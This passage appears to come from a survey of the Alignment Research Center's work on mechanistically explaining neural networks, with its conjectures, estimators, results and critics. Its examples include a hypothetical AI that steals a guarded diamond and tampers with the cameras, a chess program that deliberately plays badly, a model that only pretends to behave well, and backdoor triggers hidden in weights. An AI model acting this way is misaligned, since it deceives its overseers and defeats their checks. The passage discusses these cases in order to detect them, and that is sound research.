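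The function tanh meets this condition because it is symmetric about zero. ReLU does not, because it is never negative and its average is about 0.40. Subtracting 0.40 from its output is enough to fix this. Their formula gives these correlations for two inputs that start at 0.50:

| Activation function | Start | One layer later | Two layers later | Three layers later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
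| ReLU minus 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With ordinary ReLU, the correlation eventually approaches 1, so a very deep random network treats almost all inputs alike.

The proof uses an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. It shows only that the remaining dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small. Neural networks might need exponentially wide layers to match that.

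Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The property meant to be rare is that no input made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. As written, this property does not seem rare enough. A random function would give all-negative outputs with probability 2^−n on each of the 2^n inputs, so it would have the property about 37 per cent of the time, but V is allowed to accept only 1 per cent of networks. The property would be extremely rare if it instead required that no input make the first half of the outputs all negative.

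They take no position on whether their conjecture is true, but they say that if ARC's original version is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

The no-coincidence conjecture is about yes-or-no properties. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* extends the idea to numerical estimates, such as how often a network produces a catastrophic output. The usual way to estimate such a rate is to run the network on random inputs and average the results.

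ARC's matching sampling principle says that every network architecture should have an estimator that does at least as well as sampling when given the right advice for the network's weights. The estimator's average squared error must be no larger than sampling's, and it may take at most a constant factor longer to run. Suitable advice must exist for every choice of weights and be no longer than the weights themselves, up to a constant factor. The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the network's structure and does not assume that the inputs tested so far are typical. ARC has no formal definition of this term.

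Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, only the first ten of which affect the result, and returns 1 on 49 per cent of inputs. Sampling takes about 10,000 runs to tell 49 per cent from 50. If the advice identifies the ten relevant bits, an estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. But if it has time for only 512 runs, it does only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling in general.

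If the advice were written for a known question, it could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the advice to be written first, and then has the estimator answer a randomly chosen question about the network.

Matching sampling is a weak guarantee for very rare events, because an estimator that always returns zero does just as well as a sample too small to contain any. ARC hopes an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they have more structure to use. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while waiting for all three events to occur together takes about 10^18.

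### Building the advice during training

Advice is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC proposes a second version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training. It receives the same random seeds as the training algorithm, so it can follow every step. As training adds structure to the weights, the explaining algorithm records that structure in the advice. It may use only a constant factor more computation than training. If it used the same amount, for example, the total computation would double.

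This version requires that the advice can be found, but not that it can be checked. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm can record that this happened, but may have no short way to prove it to someone who sees only the final weights. ARC accepts this because the principle already guarantees accurate estimates on average over training runs.

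If an explaining algorithm has access to the process by which a trainer hides a key in obfuscated weights, it can copy the key. This would not help a customer who receives only the finished network from someone they don't trust.

The principle concerns average answers to random questions, so it also doesn't require the estimator to find the close collisions in Bogdanov and colleagues' networks. An estimator can match sampling without finding a rare pair of inputs that sampling would also miss.

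Nobody has proved that explaining a network is about as easy as training it. The Alignment Research Center's post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named the search for sufficiently specific explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. Christiano (2026) later wrote in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable at less than 50–50.

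### Results for random and trained networks

The strongest published result so far is about untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the average output of a particular multilayer perceptron with random weights over Gaussian inputs. The algorithm works from the weights, without running the network on any input.

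The algorithm describes the distribution of values in each layer with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and approximates the cumulants of each layer in turn. Including higher orders improves accuracy in wide networks but takes more computation.

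Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, n units per layer and polynomial activation functions, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of about n when the required error is small enough. In tests on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, measured in arithmetic operations, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These figures don't translate directly into running time, because minor operations take up most of the time in the current code.

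The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, it estimated how often an internal value of a four-layer network exceeded a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30 per cent for probabilities of around two in a million, where that many samples would usually include no such event.

These networks are random, so the estimator needs no advice, and the results do not show whether useful advice exists for trained networks. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary SGD. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as training changed the weights. Extending the method to trained networks will probably require access to the training history.

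ARC reported partial progress in 2025 on two-layer networks where only the second layer is trained. The advice is long enough to hold the coefficients that describe the network's function, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn them during training. The remaining problem was to sum an infinite series involving those coefficients quickly enough. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

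In a reply to a comment on his post, Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest fully trained networks, and that explaining the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of small trained models, would be a huge milestone. Another commenter claims to have done this, including for a model with 432 weights, but the code is private and nobody in the discussion confirms the claim.

### Matolcsi's objections

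David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025 and left sceptical of its larger plan. The center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his three posts on the subject to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi's greatest concern is facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words often appear together in its training data. Some such facts have to be left unexplained. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" is also left unexplained, we can't use the explanation to tell whether the model is only pretending. He saw no clear way to separate the two kinds of fact.

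A related problem is deciding what to explain first. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm rewarded for finding deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the network never used, before it reaches signs of deception.

An explanation that appeals to goals can also leave out how an outcome came about. We can explain why a shop's shelves are full by saying that competent staff want them full, without knowing how each delivery happens. Similarly, if an AI system guards a diamond, we could explain why the cameras show the diamond by saying that the system is competent and wants them to show it. That explanation would be just as true if the system had stolen the diamond and tampered with the cameras.

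The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has changed its plans since he left. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says his posts don't reflect much of what is now central to its research. ARC now aims to completely explain purely computational systems, such as one chess program playing another, and to keep this separate from learning facts about the outside world. This gives ARC a clearer first problem, but language models learn from human text, so ARC will still have to decide which facts about that text to take as given.

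### Full, compact and partial explanations

ARC intends its explanations to be used by algorithms rather than read by people, so they could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand. In Christiano's example of a chess program, the explanation should let an estimator predict how often the program wins from a given position more efficiently than by playing the games. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, the estimated chance of winning would fall there, but the output would not show that the bad play was deliberate. A person also could not learn the rules of chess from the explanation.

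Someone who wants to extract a small HMM with named states has almost the opposite aim. They want a model that people can study, and may accept a less complete account to get it. Most interpretability research tries only to explain single behaviours, such as how a network completes a particular kind of sentence. Different hardness results apply to these aims.

| Aim | Main theoretical obstacles | What they leave open |
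|---|---|---|
| A full explanation for an algorithm to use | Obfuscation can hide it from anyone with only the weights; unless NP = coNP, no verifier can be right about every circuit | Short advice might still exist, and an algorithm might record it during training |
| A compact model for people to read | A small model may not exist; finding the fewest hidden states is NP-hard; the states have no labels | Many small or well-structured models are easy to recover |
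| An account of one behaviour | Finding the smallest circuit responsible is hard in the worst case; rare exceptions are hard to rule out | A larger circuit, or an answer to one specific question, may be easy to find |

The case for partial accounts is that they are enough for many practical tasks. Dunbar and Aaronson cite work on detecting backdoors, steering behaviour and removing knowledge as examples of methods that use a network's internals. Researchers can test such a method by changing the relevant part of the network and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. They do not need to explain the rest of the network first, and the method can be useful even if many other behaviours have no simple explanation.

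Christiano's own estimates give this view some support. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the remaining cases, methods that do not depend on a full explanation could in principle be good enough, though he warns that developers might still apply them badly. Matolcsi thinks ARC is more likely to produce a useful practical technique than the complete explanations it is looking for.

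Partial accounts are weakest when someone needs to show that a behaviour never occurs. If researchers find the part of a network that responds to one backdoor trigger and remove it, they can check that this trigger no longer works. But their account gives them no reason to rule out a second trigger elsewhere in the weights.
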